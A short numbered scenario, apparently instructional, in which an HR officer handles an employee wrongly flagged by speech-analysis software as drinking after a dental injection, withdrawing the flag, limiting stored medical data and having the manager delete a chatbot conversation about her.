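1. She writes to Anna Berg in human resources that evening. She says she had a dental injection at one o'clock, offers to show the appointment card to Berg but not to her manager, and asks who has seen the list.
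2. On 4 November Berg blocks access to the list and marks it as disputed. She checks the card before she looks at the percentages.
3. Berg looks for evidence of drinking other than the software's figure and finds none. She doesn't ask Maria to prove that she was paying attention.
4. On 6 November Berg withdraws the whole list. She doesn't record "dental treatment" in its place, because the employer has no need to keep that information.
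5. She tells the manager that Maria's speech had an ordinary, temporary cause unrelated to alcohol or effort, and that he must not use the list.
6. The manager admits that he pasted the list into a chatbot while drafting Maria's annual review. He deletes the conversation and any saved note about her, and Berg checks the new draft.
7. Berg asks the developer to retest the software on people with numb mouths, and reviews other calls it flagged that month.

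Maria should get the same result even without an appointment card, because the employer would still have nothing to support the label. Her manager might find the label harder to forget, though, since Berg could not confirm another cause. If a colleague had seen her drinking before the call, Berg could investigate that report, and Maria could respond to the colleague's account rather than to a percentage.
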